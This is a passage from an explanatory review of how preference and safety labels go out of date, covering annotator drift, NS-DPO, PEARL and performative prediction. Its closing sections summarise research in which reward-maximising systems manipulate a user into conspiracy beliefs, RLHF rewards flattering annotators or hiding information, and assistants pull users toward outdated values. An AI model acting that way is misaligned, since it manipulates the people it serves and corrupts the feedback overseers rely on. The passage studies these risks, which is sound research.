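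Much of the fall may have a simpler cause, which is that hateful posts became a smaller share of the sample. One of the weakest models caught no hateful posts in any year, apparently because it called every post harmless. Its scores for the non-hateful posts imply that hateful posts made up about half of the sample in 2017 but only about 30% in 2022. When hateful posts are rarer, a model has fewer chances to catch one and more chances to flag a harmless post by mistake. A model that always catches 80% of hateful posts and wrongly flags 30% of the others would score 0.76 on the 2017 mix and 0.64 on the 2022 mix. On these figures, the changing mix could account for roughly three-quarters of GPT-4o's decline.

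The years in this comparison are also when people wrote the posts, not when annotators judged them, so the comparison cannot show that annotators' standards changed. *HALTT* (2026), a project on hateful vocabulary over more than a century, cites other studies in which hate-speech classifiers did much worse on posts written long before or after their training data. These results are a good reason to keep testing classifiers on recent posts, but changing norms are only one of several possible explanations for them.

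### Changes that only look like new norms

Sometimes vocabulary changes while the norm stays the same. In a second experiment, Di Bonaventura and colleagues replaced one word in each of 341 sentences with a newer term, keeping the meaning the same. GPT-4o's classification of the sentence as hateful or not changed in 9.4% of cases, and six of the 20 models had changes in more than 10%.

People also change their answers within days. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), a study of a rhetorical habit in research papers, two annotators each unknowingly labelled 80 items twice. One repeated their original label on 61 items and the other on 67. In one group of recent papers, the second annotator found 5.6% of items annoying in the first batch and 10.0% in the second. The annotator labelled the two batches on different days, and the rate was flat within each, so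 mood or a slightly different reading of the task seems a more likely cause than a new social norm.

Annotators may also get better at the work. In *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (2026), annotators labeled social influence techniques in the same texts at the start and end of a project. Their agreement with their own earlier labels averaged only 0.44, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. Experts were more consistent (0.51) than non-experts (0.39), but even they changed many labels. According to the study, perfect agreement would have ruled out any gain in competence.

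A developer who repeats a question from 2022 should therefore expect some different answers even if norms have not changed. The direction of the changes is more informative than their number. If 20 of 80 labels change, ten in each direction, ordinary inconsistency is enough to explain the result. If 18 change from acceptable to offensive and two change the other way, chance is unlikely to be the cause, because a split at least that uneven would occur only about once in 2,500 times if both directions were equally likely. The cause could still be new instructions or more experience rather than a change in norms, just as retraining probably caused the one-sided change in Perspective's scores.

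### How fast norms move

Gallup has asked US adults since 1996 whether the law should recognise same-sex marriages. Support rose from 27% that year to 71% in 2023, an average of 1.6 percentage points a year. This is an unusually large change for a moral question, but at that rate opinion moves only about 0.2 points during a six-week labelling contract. Even with 1,000 independent annotators, a developer could not detect that shift. Over five years, however, opinion would move about 8 points. Changing norms are therefore mainly a problem for developers who reuse old labels or present them as current opinion.

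Most everyday norms seem to change far more slowly. *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures* (2025) compares surveys from 2000–03 and 2023–24 in 22 societies. Both times, people rated 12 behaviours in ten situations, such as kissing on a bus or arguing in a library, on a six-point scale from extremely inappropriate to extremely appropriate.

| Behaviour | Average change in rating | Societies where the rating rose |
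|---|---|---|
| Crying | +0.56 | 100% |
| Listening to music on headphones | +0.48 | 95.5% |
| Singing | 0.00 | 40.9% |
| Arguing | −0.31 | 13.6% |
| Flirting | −0.34 | 18.2% |

Even the largest of the 12 changes, for crying, was only about a ninth of the scale. People still consider most of the same behaviour inappropriate as they did 20 years ago. This is a serious objection to the idea that old labels quickly lose their meaning, although the survey covers ordinary behaviour and not the contested language about social groups that many safety labels concern. Still, a developer has no reason to assume that every norm is changing as fast as opinion on same-sex marriage did.

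The small changes the survey found were consistent across societies, which suggests they are not just noise. They could partly reflect differences in who took part, since the newer survey used convenience samples, though the analysis adjusted for age and gender.

*Appropriateness ratings of everyday behaviors in the United States* (Eriksson, Strimling and Vartanova, 2023) compares ratings of 14 behaviours from 1974 and 2023. Most behaviours were rated somewhat less acceptable in 2023, especially fighting and arguing. But the 1974 raters were students, while the 555 people in 2023 were much more varied, so the change may partly reflect who gave the ratings.

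Eriksson and colleagues think this difference is unlikely to explain their findings. In the 2023 data, average ratings correlated at 0.97 or more between men and women, younger and older people, graduates and non-graduates, and liberals and conservatives. These correlations support the finding that fighting and arguing lost more approval than other behaviours, but they are weaker evidence for the general decline, because correlation doesn't measure differences in level. If students rated every behaviour one point higher than everyone else did, the two sets of ratings would still correlate perfectly.

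### When the written rules change

A label can also go out of date because a company rewrites its instructions. In January 2025, Meta revised the hate-speech policy for Facebook and Instagram and renamed it Hateful Conduct. Among other changes, the new version permits users to call people mentally ill because of their sexual orientation or gender identity. A moderator applying the policy would have labeled such a post a violation before the revision but not after it, whatever the moderator or the public thought of it.

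Developers of language models also revise their rules. In October 2026, OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave. According to *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, the guidance now follows five values, including honesty and care, and relies more on the model's judgment. OpenAI also retired much of the detailed guidance on style. When it published the first version in 2024, OpenAI said it intended data labellers to use the document as a guideline, so a revision can change the question annotators are answering.

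A project's instructions might at first tell annotators to prefer the shorter of two accurate replies. Their labels then record which reply fitted the rule. Once the developer drops the rule, annotators decide which reply is more useful, and many may choose the longer one. A reward model trained on both sets of labels would treat the difference as disagreement about quality. To avoid this, the developer needs to record which version of the instructions each annotator used. It can then keep the old labels that the revision does not affect and ask annotators to redo the rest.

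Annotators can agree on a label without having followed the guidelines. For *Beyond the Keyword* (2026), two annotators sorted 1,000 Arabic posts related to anxiety into categories and agreed on 511. Two of the study's authors then checked every post against the written guidelines and changed 120 of the 511 agreed labels (23.5%). Some changes may have corrected mistakes, while others may reflect the reviewers' own reading of the categories. Either way, labels could change considerably if a developer applied the same rulebook more strictly.

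### One old label and three roles for the annotator

How a developer should treat an outdated label depends on the annotator's role. Coyne distinguishes three roles. Annotators may extend the designers' own judgment to cases the designers have no time to consider, provide evidence about something such as a fact or the community's opinion, or exercise authority. An annotator with authority gives the developer a reason to act because of who they are, not because they are likely to be right. Coyne uses this distinction to discuss how developers should collect and combine labels, but it also helps to decide when a label has expired.

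In a hypothetical example, a group of annotators in 2022 compared two replies about travelling by train with a wheelchair. Reply A was warm but referred to "wheelchair-bound passengers", while reply B was curt and referred to "wheelchair users". Sixty percent of the group chose A as more respectful, but only 30% of a similar group did in 2026.

If the annotator was **extending the designers' judgment**, the new poll does not show whether the label is out of date. It is out of date only if the designers would now choose B. The designers may change the label without asking anyone and may reasonably test annotators against their own answers. They also remain fully responsible for the result.

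If the annotator was **providing evidence**, the developer has to ask what the evidence was about. As evidence of community opinion, the old label is still a good record of 2022, like an old opinion poll, but the developer should use the new figure of 30% for a model that people will use now. Coyne recommends keeping the percentage instead of reducing it to a majority verdict, since the developer also wants to know how divided opinion is.

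The label could instead be evidence of a moral fact about which reply shows more respect. Then the newer label is not necessarily better, because a whole community can be wrong in either year. The developer should ask which annotators were in a better position to judge. Wheelchair users may notice a slight that others miss, so their labels might deserve more weight, whichever year they come from.

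If the annotator was **exercising authority**, the old label resembles a vote in a legislature. A law stays in force even when public opinion turns against it. Similarly, the designers should convene a new group to decide again rather than quietly discard a decision they had promised to respect. How often to do this is a political question, because more frequent votes follow opinion more closely but give people less time to reconsider a passing mood.

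Few existing labels could have this kind of authority. According to Coyne, the annotators would have to be a random or representative group, and the developer would probably also have to agree to be bound by their labels. Contractors whom a vendor hires for their skills and can dismiss for disagreeing with the client meet neither condition.

Annotators already play different roles in well-known datasets. In their 2022 paper on InstructGPT, an early model trained with RLHF, OpenAI's researchers wrote that they were aligning it to "our preferences". They also tended to reject applicants who agreed with them less than 75% of the time. In the same year, Anthropic's researchers let crowd workers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" largely "as they see fit". Coyne classes OpenAI's approach as extension and Anthropic's as evidence. OpenAI's labels therefore become outdated when its researchers change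 their minds, while Anthropic's may become outdated when the views of people like its crowd workers change.

Even the annotators are often unsure whose standards they should apply. OpenAI's instructions asked them to make sure that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless". Coyne points out that an annotator could read this as asking them to apply company policy, their own view or the community's standards. If annotators read it differently, their labels would go out of date for different reasons, and nobody could later tell which labels to replace.

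Coyne proposes splitting the task into separate questions and giving annotators the role that suits each one. Designers could decide on tone, people with relevant knowledge could assess factual accuracy, and a sample of the community could judge offensiveness. A representative group could have authority on politically controversial subjects. This would cost more than asking one general question, but a developer could save some of the money by renewing each set of labels only as often as its subject requires. Labels about drug doses would need replacing when the medical evidence changed, while labels about offensive language would need a fresh sample every few years. Without such renewal, developers risk what *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) calls value lock-in, in which AI systems hold people to values that no longer suit their circumstances.

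## Learning from preferences that drift

A developer with several years of labels could replace the old ones, but this is expensive, and many of them are still accurate. It could instead train on all the labels and give the newer ones more weight. Son and colleagues developed a method of this kind for DPO, called non-stationary DPO (NS-DPO), and derived a limit on its error. The limit depends on how much preferences have changed, which the developer has to assume.

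### A score that depends on the date

The time-dependent Bradley-Terry model gives each output a score for each point in time:

```
P(A preferred to B at time t) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A, t) − r(B, t)))
```

Few developers have enough labels to estimate a separate set of scores for every week. NS-DPO estimates only the current scores, and treats an old label as weaker evidence about them than a new one. It minimises

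```
loss = − sum over labels of γ^age × log P_now(chosen preferred to rejected)
```

The age of a label is the number of time steps since the annotator gave it, starting at 0 for the newest. P_now is the Bradley-Terry probability under the current scores, which NS-DPO calculates from the same log-ratios as ordinary DPO. The discount γ lies between 0 and 1, and as it approaches 1, the loss approaches the ordinary DPO loss. Beyond the data ordinary DPO uses, the developer needs only the date of each label.

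With a discount of 0.95, a label loses about half its weight in 14 steps and 99.4% in 100 steps. If each step has the same number of labels, the weights of all the steps add up to 1/(1 − 0.95) = 20. The method therefore has an effective memory of about 20 steps, although no label's weight ever reaches zero.

### Discounts, windows and restarts

A sliding window gives full weight to the most recent labels and none to the rest. A restart discards all labels collected before a certain date, either on a fixed schedule or when there are signs that preferences have changed.

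We can compare them using the earlier example, in which the true score gap between A and B falls from 1 to 0 halfway through the collection period. The period has 100 steps with 100 labels each, and the developer wants to know the gap at the end, which is 0.

| Method | Fitted gap | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| All labels weighted equally | 0.47 | 0.02 |
| Discount of 0.95 | 0.07 | 0.03 |
| Window of 20 steps | 0.00 | 0.04 |
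| Window of 60 steps | 0.15 | 0.03 |
| Restart at the moment of change | 0.00 | 0.03 |

A restart works best here, but only because the developer knows when the change happened. The short window also avoids the old labels, but it discards 30 steps of good ones. The long window includes ten steps of outdated labels and weights them as heavily as the newest. The discount introduces a small error but doesn't require an exact date, which is useful when change is gradual and there is no right moment to restart.

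Son and colleagues found a similar pattern in a simulation with eight features and 20 labels per step. Preferences stayed the same for 33 steps, shifted gradually over the next 33 and then stayed at their new values. Windows and discounts both beat ordinary DPO. The best window covered 33 steps, almost exactly the final stable period, and wider windows did worse because they included conflicting labels. NS-DPO reached the same accuracy in fewer training steps and stayed above 80% for any discount from 0.5 to 0.97.

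All three methods make the result depend on fewer labels. With a discount factor of 0.95, the last five of 100 steps hold 23% of the total weight instead of 5%, so anyone who misreports late in the period also has more influence.

### The variation budget

To choose a discount, Son and colleagues use a variation budget, an assumed upper limit on the total amount of preference drift over a period. They represent the preferences at each step t by a list of d weights, θ(t), one for each feature of an output. A budget of B means that

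```
|θ(2) − θ(1)| + |θ(3) − θ(2)| + ... + |θ(T) − θ(T−1)| ≤ B
```

where the bars stand for the distance between two lists of weights. The budget limits only the total, so preferences may change a little at every step or all at once. Reversals count as well. If the weight on caution falls from 1 to 0 and later returns to 1, it uses up a budget of 2, even though preferences have ended where they began.

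A budget can also apply to one person. *PREFER* (Roy, Capponi and Goyal, 2026) defines one for each user of a system that summarises product reviews. A user's weights on aspects such as durability and value for money add up to 1, so moving 0.3 from one aspect to another uses 0.6. The system cannot observe these weights, so it cannot add up the changes.

Son and colleagues set the discount to

```
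γ = 1 − √( B / (d × T) )
```

With a budget of 2, eight features and 100 steps, the discount is 1 − √(2/800), or 0.95. Expecting more drift shortens the memory, but the square root reduces the effect of a wrong guess about the budget. If the right budget were 8, the formula would have given a discount of 0.90 and a memory of 10 steps instead of 20.

The formula is less useful for a language model, which may represent an output with 4,000 features instead of eight. With the same budget and number of steps, the discount becomes 0.998 and the memory grows to about 450 steps, which is longer than the whole period. With this many features, a discount of 0.95 would require a budget of 1,000. Son and colleagues do not use the formula in their language-model experiments.

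The result also depends on how the developer divides time into steps. If a step is a week, the first example gives a memory of 20 weeks. If the developer counts the same 100 weeks as 700 days, with the same labels and the same total drift, the formula gives a memory of 53 days, or less than eight weeks. The formula therefore shows how the discount should change as the data grow, but a developer can't use it to decide how many months of labels to trust.

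### What the error bound promises

Regret is the amount by which the trained system falls short of the best possible system, judged by current preferences. The main theorem in Son and colleagues' paper covers a simplified system, in which a weighted sum of known features determines how likely each output is. Leaving out constants and logarithms, it states that with high probability

```
regret ≤ d × √B / n^(1/4)
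```

where n is the number of labels. Halving this limit takes 16 times as many labels, while the 1/√n rate for stationary preferences requires only four times as many. With eight features, a budget of 2 and 10,000 labels, the limit is about 1.1. Constants aside, that is uninformative if scores lie between 0 and 1.

The proof also assumes that labels arrive at every step and that the number per step stays within a fixed range. Collecting 16 times the data therefore takes 16 times as long, and the limit halves only if total drift is no greater than before. If preferences keep moving at the same pace, total drift also grows 16-fold, and the limit doubles. For a norm that changes steadily for decades, as US opinion on same-sex marriage did, a longer record does not strengthen this guarantee.

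A more serious problem is that the theorem fails for one kind of drift its assumptions allow. Suppose preferences stay the same throughout the collection period and then change just before training. The change can fit within the budget, but no label reflects it. The labels would look the same if nothing had changed, so no method could choose the right system in both cases, however many labels it had. Yet according to the theorem, regret shrinks towards zero as labels accumulate.

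The error appears to come from a step in the proof that replaces a sum over all pairs of time steps with twice the sum over half of them, which undercounts changes near the end of the period. Without that step, the part of the limit due to drift is proportional to B and does not shrink as the period gets longer.

A shrinking limit is more plausible if preferences were steady for some time before training. Suppose the discount is 0.95 and the data covers 100 steps. If preferences changed 60 steps ago, labels from before the change carry only 4% of the weight. If preferences changed five steps ago, the outdated labels carry 77%.

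Even a correct theorem of this kind would need a known drift budget B, as Son and colleagues assume. A developer who doesn't know the budget can conclude only that regret is below a certain limit if preferences drifted by no more than B. If the developer assumes a budget of 2 but the real drift is 8, and the discount is unchanged, the part of the limit that comes from drift is four times as large as the developer calculated.

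The labels don't determine what the budget B should be. They contain no information about how preferences changed after the last label was collected, or on subjects that annotators saw only once. A new vendor or new instructions can also look like drift. The budget doesn't distinguish changes in society from changes that the model causes.

A developer can still choose a useful discount without knowing B. It could set aside the newest labels, train a model on the rest with each of several discounts, and keep the discount whose model best predicts the newest labels. A wide range of discounts worked in the simulation, which suggests that the choice need not be exact. But this test only shows which discount would have worked for the newest labels, so it does not bound the error if preferences change again.

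### Tests with simulated drift

Son and colleagues also tested NS-DPO on Llama-2-7B, a small language model that Meta released in 2023. They measured its accuracy on new comparisons, judged by preferences at the end of the period.

One set of tests used survey answers from different countries to imitate a gradual change in opinion. The labels followed US opinion for the first third of the period, moved towards German, Japanese or Brazilian opinion in the second and stayed there in the last. NS-DPO's accuracy was above 60%, compared with about 55% for methods that ignored the dates. Adding the date to each prompt made no meaningful difference to ordinary DPO's accuracy.

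An accuracy of 60% is modest when guessing would give 50%, but even a perfect model could not reach 100%, because the labels were drawn at random from the opinion shares. If 70% of a country's respondents prefer one answer, the best possible accuracy on those labels is 70%. Son and colleagues also kept only answers whose shares differed by at least 20 percentage points between the two countries, so the simulated change was large by design.

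In another set of tests, two existing reward models replaced annotators. One supplied the labels up to step 50, 65 or 80 of 100, and the other supplied the rest. When the switch came late and the two models disagreed about most pairs, NS-DPO was up to about 20 percentage points more accurate than the stationary methods.

When preferences switch at step 81 of 100, only 20% of the labels reflect the new preferences, so a method that weights all labels equally mostly learns the old ones. Discounting older labels by a factor of 0.95 per step raises the new labels' share of the weight to 65%. If the switch had come at step 91, their share would have been only 40%, and the old preferences would still have dominated.

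When the two reward models disagreed on 70% of pairs or fewer, ordinary DPO did about as well as NS-DPO. This is reassuring for developers with old labels, since few real changes in norms would reverse people's preferences on close to 70% of comparisons. NS-DPO also matched ordinary DPO when there was no drift, so using it unnecessarily did no visible harm in that test.

A third set of tests switched from labels that rewarded helpfulness to labels that rewarded safety. NS-DPO again did better, and its advantage was larger when the switch was more recent. However, Son and colleagues calculated the discount from the known date of the switch. For a switch at step 81, their rule gives a discount of about 0.76, which corresponds to a memory of roughly four steps. A developer with real labels would not know the date, so these results only show how the method can perform when that information is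 available. With a gradual change from helpfulness to safety, NS-DPO's accuracy was more than 10 points higher than ordinary DPO's, although the size of the gain depended on the discount.

### Drift in real votes

No published work appears to test NS-DPO on drift in real labels. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, measured how real labels changed on Chatbot Arena. They examined 1.26 million votes from May 2023 to August 2024, all on pairs of models whose versions had not changed. Visitors could pick a winner, declare a tie or say that both replies were bad.

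People became harder to satisfy without changing their minds about which model was better. For the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, from a base that averaged 17.1%. It rose in each of 14 pairs with many votes in both years, from 15.5% to 23.3% on average. When voters did pick a winner, the stronger model's share of the wins showed no trend in 2024.

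Changes in the prompts or the voters could have produced the rise, so Chen and colleagues checked for both. The rise remained when they accounted for the prompts' language, content and difficulty. Among voters who returned over at least a month, it was 1.90 points a month. Newcomers in 2024 were also stricter from their first recorded vote than newcomers in 2023 had been. Voters were identified by internet address, so some may be several people in one household or office. Still, a change in who voted is unlikely to explain the whole pattern.

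These results support the idea that a general rise in strictness affects side-by-side comparisons less than separate judgments of each reply. They also weaken the case for discounting ordinary preference labels by age. If the preferences behind a comparison are stable, a discount of 0.95 over 100 steps corrects nothing and makes the standard error about 60% larger. *Leaderboard Hacking* reports that the site currently gives every vote equal weight regardless of age, which may therefore be reasonable for ranking unchanged models.

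The problem is much larger for labels that mark whether a reply is acceptable, but there are remedies besides discounting. For each model, Chen and colleagues used votes on other unchanged models to estimate the monthly change in voters' strictness, then subtracted that change from the model's results. This reduced the average upward trend from 1.40 points a month to 0.19. It worked because voters had become stricter about nearly all the models together.

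The stable comparisons are limited evidence because they cover less than eight months of 2024 and average over every subject that visitors asked about. Preferences about a contested term could reverse without affecting how often one model beats another overall.

### Preferences that change after training

NS-DPO learns from a fixed set of labels, and the developer then releases a model that no longer changes. Even if the discount is perfect, the model will go out of date when preferences next shift. *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* (Liang, Kruk and colleagues, 2026) proves a simple version of this for a personal assistant.

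In one example, an assistant has learned that a user called Kate likes tea when she is sleepy. Kate comes to prefer coffee, but the assistant treats her preference as settled and brings tea again without asking. If it never uses feedback after acting, what it observes before each task is the same whether or not her preference has changed. The expected number of mistakes therefore grows in proportion to the number of tasks.

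If the assistant updates its memory after a correction, it makes at most about one mistake per change, or about ten mistakes if there are ten changes over 1,000 tasks. The proof assumes that Kate corrects the first mistake after each change and that her correction reveals the right action. It also assumes that the assistant asks questions in advance only when it is unsure. An assistant that checked before every task could avoid these mistakes, but few people would want to use it.

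Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy (2026), in *PEARL*, prove a related result for a system that chooses replies for many users. Suppose the system stops learning, and some users' preferences then reverse so that their favourite kind of reply becomes the worst. The expected total loss is at least

```
share of users who changed × number of later interactions × average loss per interaction
```

If 30% of users' preferences change and each interaction with those users loses 0.4 points, the total loss after 10,000 interactions is at least 1,200 points. In one experiment, a model that stopped learning before 75% of users' preferences changed earned an average rating of 0.480 out of 1, compared with 0.537 for choosing replies at random.

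### When only some users change

A discount reduces the weight of every old label, including those from people whose preferences have stayed the same. Even people who change usually change only some of their preferences. A user who once wanted short replies and now wants detailed ones probably still wants them to be accurate. PEARL is a method for forgetting only the information that is out of date.

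One method uses a small neural network to predict how a user would rate each of several candidate replies, then shows the user one of them. It also records how much evidence it has about each combination of features. It tends to choose replies with high predicted ratings, but also tries replies it has little evidence about, especially for users whose ratings it has recently predicted badly.

After each rating, PEARL compares the size of its error with a running average of its errors for that user. If the new error is larger, PEARL lowers its confidence in the features of the reply it just showed, in proportion to the square of the error. It does not change its confidence in unrelated features. PEARL therefore does not need a known variation budget to decide when to lower its confidence.

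If preferences have changed along five of 128 independent directions, a uniform discount has to add about 25 times as much total uncertainty as selective forgetting to produce the same increase in those five. This assumes the system was about equally confident in every direction beforehand.

Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy tested PEARL on PRISM, the dataset of chatbot ratings by 1,500 people. They simulated drift by turning some users' ratings upside down, so that the highest became the lowest. These are the average ratings when half of the users changed, after ten passes through the data:

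| Method | Average rating, from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|
| PEARL | 0.641 |
| Best restart rule | 0.621 |
| PEARL without selective forgetting | 0.616 |
| Discount of 0.999 | 0.614 |
| Always choosing the highest predicted rating | 0.601 |
| Discount of 0.99 | 0.581 |
| Best sliding window | 0.560 |
| Random choice | 0.542 |

Windows did well in Son and colleagues' simulation, where everyone's preferences changed together and the old labels were misleading. Here they did worse than not forgetting at all, because half the users' preferences had not changed and their old ratings were still accurate. The best way to forget old ratings therefore depends on whose preferences have changed as well as on how much.

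The experiment tests only part of the argument for PEARL. It inverted all the ratings of some users, so no user's preferences changed only in part. When Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy made the change gradual, selective forgetting added only 0.2 percentage points (0.641 compared with 0.639).

Most of the benefit also took several passes to appear, and real users will not rate the same replies ten times. After a single pass, PEARL scored 4.7 points higher than the simple rule of choosing the highest predicted rating when 75% of users had changed. Its lead was only 0.4 points when 50% had changed, which could be due to chance, and it was 1.3 points behind when 25% had changed.

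PEARL may also treat noise as drift. Its running average gives 70% of the weight to the latest error, so it reacts after a single surprising rating. In about 40% of interactions, it lowered its confidence. Ghafouri and colleagues found that one person's ratings of the same or very similar material in PRISM can vary considerably, so one unexpected rating is weak evidence that the person's preferences have changed.

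## When the model changes the people who judge it

Giving extra weight to recent labels makes sense if preferences change for reasons unrelated to the model, but the model may be one of the causes. People read a chatbot's replies for months, get used to its style and take its advice, and then some of them label the outputs of its next version. The developer trains on those labels, and the new version influences people again. In this loop, the newest labels come from people the model has had the longest to influence, so giving old labels less weight can strengthen the model's effect on its own training.

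### Accurate about people it has changed

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, study predictions that alter what they predict. For example, a bank that expects a borrower to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. In their framework, each model θ produces its own distribution of data, D(θ). A model can then be stable or best:

```
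stable:  loss of θ on D(θ) ≤ loss of θ' on D(θ)     for every other model θ'
best:    loss of θ on D(θ) ≤ loss of θ' on D(θ')    for every other model θ'
```

A stable model fits the data it produces better than any other model would, so retraining on that data returns the same model. To find the best model, a developer also has to know what data the other models would have produced.

Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a coin whose bias depends on the prediction, and their formulas also work for preferences. Suppose 60% of people would prefer reply A to reply B if they had never used the model. The more the model favours replies like A, the more people get used to them, so each percentage point by which its prediction exceeds 50% adds 0.3 points to the real share. The first model predicts 60%, and its release raises the share to 63%. The developer retrains, the new model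 predicts 63%, and the share rises to 63.9%. With μ = 0.1 for the original majority and ε = 0.3 for the strength of the influence, the predictions end up as follows:

```
stable prediction = 50% + μ / (1 − ε)  = 64.3%
best prediction   = 50% + μ / (1 − 2ε) = 75%
```

At the stable point, 64.3% of people prefer A. An auditor who compared the model's predictions with fresh labels would find no error, even though the model created 4.3 points of that majority. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) describes a stable predictor as one whose optimality "cannot be refuted on the basis of the data that it induces".

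The "best" model is best only in that it has the lowest loss, with an average squared error of 0.225 compared with 0.230 for the stable model. It predicts the share of people who choose A less accurately than the stable model does, giving 75% when the real share is 67.5%. Its loss is still slightly lower because its influence makes people's choices more uniform and therefore easier to predict. Neither model's prediction shows that 60% of people would have preferred A without the model's influence.

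Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a stable model if the loss is smooth and strongly convex and the data respond weakly enough to changes in the model. Under similar conditions, the stable model is also close to the best one, meaning the model with the lowest loss on the data that result from deploying it. Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) point out in *Outside the Echo Chamber* that the two can otherwise be far apart, and they develop methods for finding the best model directly. A developer who used such a method on preference labels could inadvertently reward the model for making people more predictable.

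Retraining may also never settle. In one of Perdomo and colleagues' examples, the outcome is always the opposite of the one the model rates as more likely, so each retraining reverses the previous one. The same would happen if users tired of long replies as soon as they became common, and then tired of short ones. The convergence proofs do not carry over directly to large language models, because their loss does not have the shape the proofs require.

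The framework also assumes that a given model produces the same data whenever the developer releases it. But people's reaction to a model may depend on the models they used before. To represent this, a developer has to track how people's preferences change.

### Past, present or future preferences

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes a user, Alice, who asks her AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later requests for unhealthy food. When she later asks it to ignore that instruction and order fast food, the assistant cannot satisfy both her past and her present preferences.

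The Dynamic Reward Markov Decision Process (DR-MDP) extends the ordinary Markov decision process, in which an agent takes actions step by step and earns a reward for each one under a fixed rule. A DR-MDP adds the state of mind of the person judging the AI, which determines how they would score each action. The AI's actions can change this state, so the person may score the same action differently afterward.

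In their main example, an AI system can either show conspiracy theories to a user called Bob or do nothing. Bob initially scores seeing them at −100, but seeing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who scores them at +100. Doing nothing scores 0. If each action is counted at the score Bob gives it at the time, showing him conspiracy theories for ten steps totals −100 + 9 × 100 = 800, so a system that maximises this total will turn him into a conspiracy theorist.

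Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives. The table applies them to Bob, starting from his original preferences.

| Preferences that count | What the system does to Bob | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Those he has at each step | Converts him if it has at least three steps | Rewards making people easier to please |
| Those he has at the end | Converts him even in one step | Ignores every earlier objection |
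| Those he has at the start | Leaves him alone | Would keep him a conspiracy theorist if he started as one |
| Those he would have had without the AI | Leaves him alone | Gives up on helping people to improve their preferences |
| Those he has at each step, with a ban on influence | Leaves him alone | May rule out nearly every action |
| Those he has now, looking one step ahead | Leaves him alone | Overlooks delayed harm, as with clickbait |
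| One set that the designer considers correct | Depends on the designer's choice | Someone has to make that choice |
| All sets he could have, each of which must rate the system at least as good as inaction | Leaves him alone | Often permits only inaction |

Ordinary RLHF involves no explicit choice among these objectives. Carroll and colleagues think it most resembles the one based on final preferences, because annotators judge a reply after reading it. If the reply has changed an annotator's mind, the label reflects the changed opinion. Training can therefore reward a model for flattering annotators, sounding authoritative or hiding information. The comparison to final preferences is an interpretation, and they note that RLHF also resembles the one-step objective, since annotators usually judge replies one at a time.

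Retraining on fresh labels does not necessarily undo the influence. Once Bob is a conspiracy theorist, he will ask for more conspiracy theories, and a reward model trained on his new labels will correctly predict that he wants them.

But influence isn't always bad. If Bob's conspiracy theories were exercise classes he hated at first and later loved, the numbers could be the same, but many people would approve of the AI's persistence. Carroll and colleagues conclude that the mathematics alone sometimes cannot identify the right objective. They use tiny examples and assume the designer knows every score in advance, so their results show that each objective can fail but not how often it would fail in practice.

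### An assistant that lags behind its user

Bob's system gains by changing him. An assistant can also hold people back without any such incentive, simply by learning what they used to value. Tomašev and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, model this form of value lock-in with three lists of numbers. V is the user's values, M is the assistant's picture of those values, and E is the environment, meaning the values that would serve the user best under current social conditions. Leaving out random exploration and the influence of other people, the lists change at each step by

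```
change in M = λ × (V − M)
change in V = α × (M − V) + w × (E − V)
```

The learning rate λ is how quickly the assistant updates its picture of the user. The influence α is how strongly it pulls the user towards that picture, and w is how quickly the user adapts to the environment. By default, λ and α are both 0.1, and w is 0.05.

If norms move steadily by one unit per step, the user and the assistant eventually follow at the same speed, some distance behind. The assistant closes a tenth of its gap to the user at each step, so it keeps up only if it is 10 units behind. From there, it pulls the user back by 0.1 × 10 = 1 unit per step. To advance by one unit anyway, the user needs the environment to pull them forward by 2 units. That pull is 0.05 times the user's distance from the environment, so the user must be 40 units behind. In general,

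```
user's lag = drift per step × (α + λ) / (λ × w)
```

Without the assistant's influence, a forward pull of 1 unit is enough, and the user lags by 20 units. The influence raises the user's lag to 40 units, and the assistant lags by 50.

The user's values still change as fast as the norms do, but they reach each point 20 steps later than they otherwise would. A step in the model does not correspond to any set length of time, so the delay could be weeks or decades.

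User satisfaction would be a poor warning sign. In this model, people decide how much to use the assistant by how well it matches their own values:

```
probability of use = e^(−5 × (distance between V and M)²)
```

At the default drift of 0.002 per step, the distance between user and assistant is 0.02 and the probability of use is 99.8%. Raising the influence from 0.1 to 0.5 would increase the user's lag from 40 to 120 steps' worth of drift but leave that distance unchanged. If preference labels also depend on how well the assistant matches its user, they will be equally favorable in both cases. Tomašev and colleagues call this a trust trap.

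A higher learning rate shortens the user's lag, from 40 at λ = 0.1 to 24 at λ = 0.5. Tomašev and colleagues caution that real systems might overshoot if they adjusted this quickly.

People's values also shape the norms around them, which can slow changes in those norms. In an extended version of the model, outside pressure such as new technology moves the norms, but institutions also pull them towards the population's average values. At a pull rate of 0.05, norms advance at half the speed that outside pressure alone would produce when the AI has no influence, and at a third of that speed under the default settings. Tomašev and colleagues call this double stagnation.

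A further extension gives every assistant some fixed values chosen by its developer. If two groups have local norms at +1 and −1, the developer's position is 0, and the assistant's updates weight the developer and the user equally, the groups would end up at +0.5 and −0.5, even if they never met. Tomašev and colleagues describe this as a persistent pull towards the developer's values rather than a slower adaptation to local norms.

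### Recovery after a sudden change

Tomašev and colleagues also simulated sudden changes in norms. After a shift of 0.8 units, they counted the steps until the population's average utility (a measure of how well values fit the environment) returned to 90% of its earlier level. Recovery took longer as the assistant's influence increased. It slowed sharply when the influence was above 0.25 and the learning rate was below 0.1, because the assistant was then strongly influencing people towards outdated values.

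A separate simulation ran for 150 steps, with a larger shift of 1.5 units at step 30. The population with an influence of 0.1 recovered quickly, but the one with an influence of 0.5, which Tomašev and colleagues describe as trapped, stayed far from the new norms and kept using its assistants heavily.

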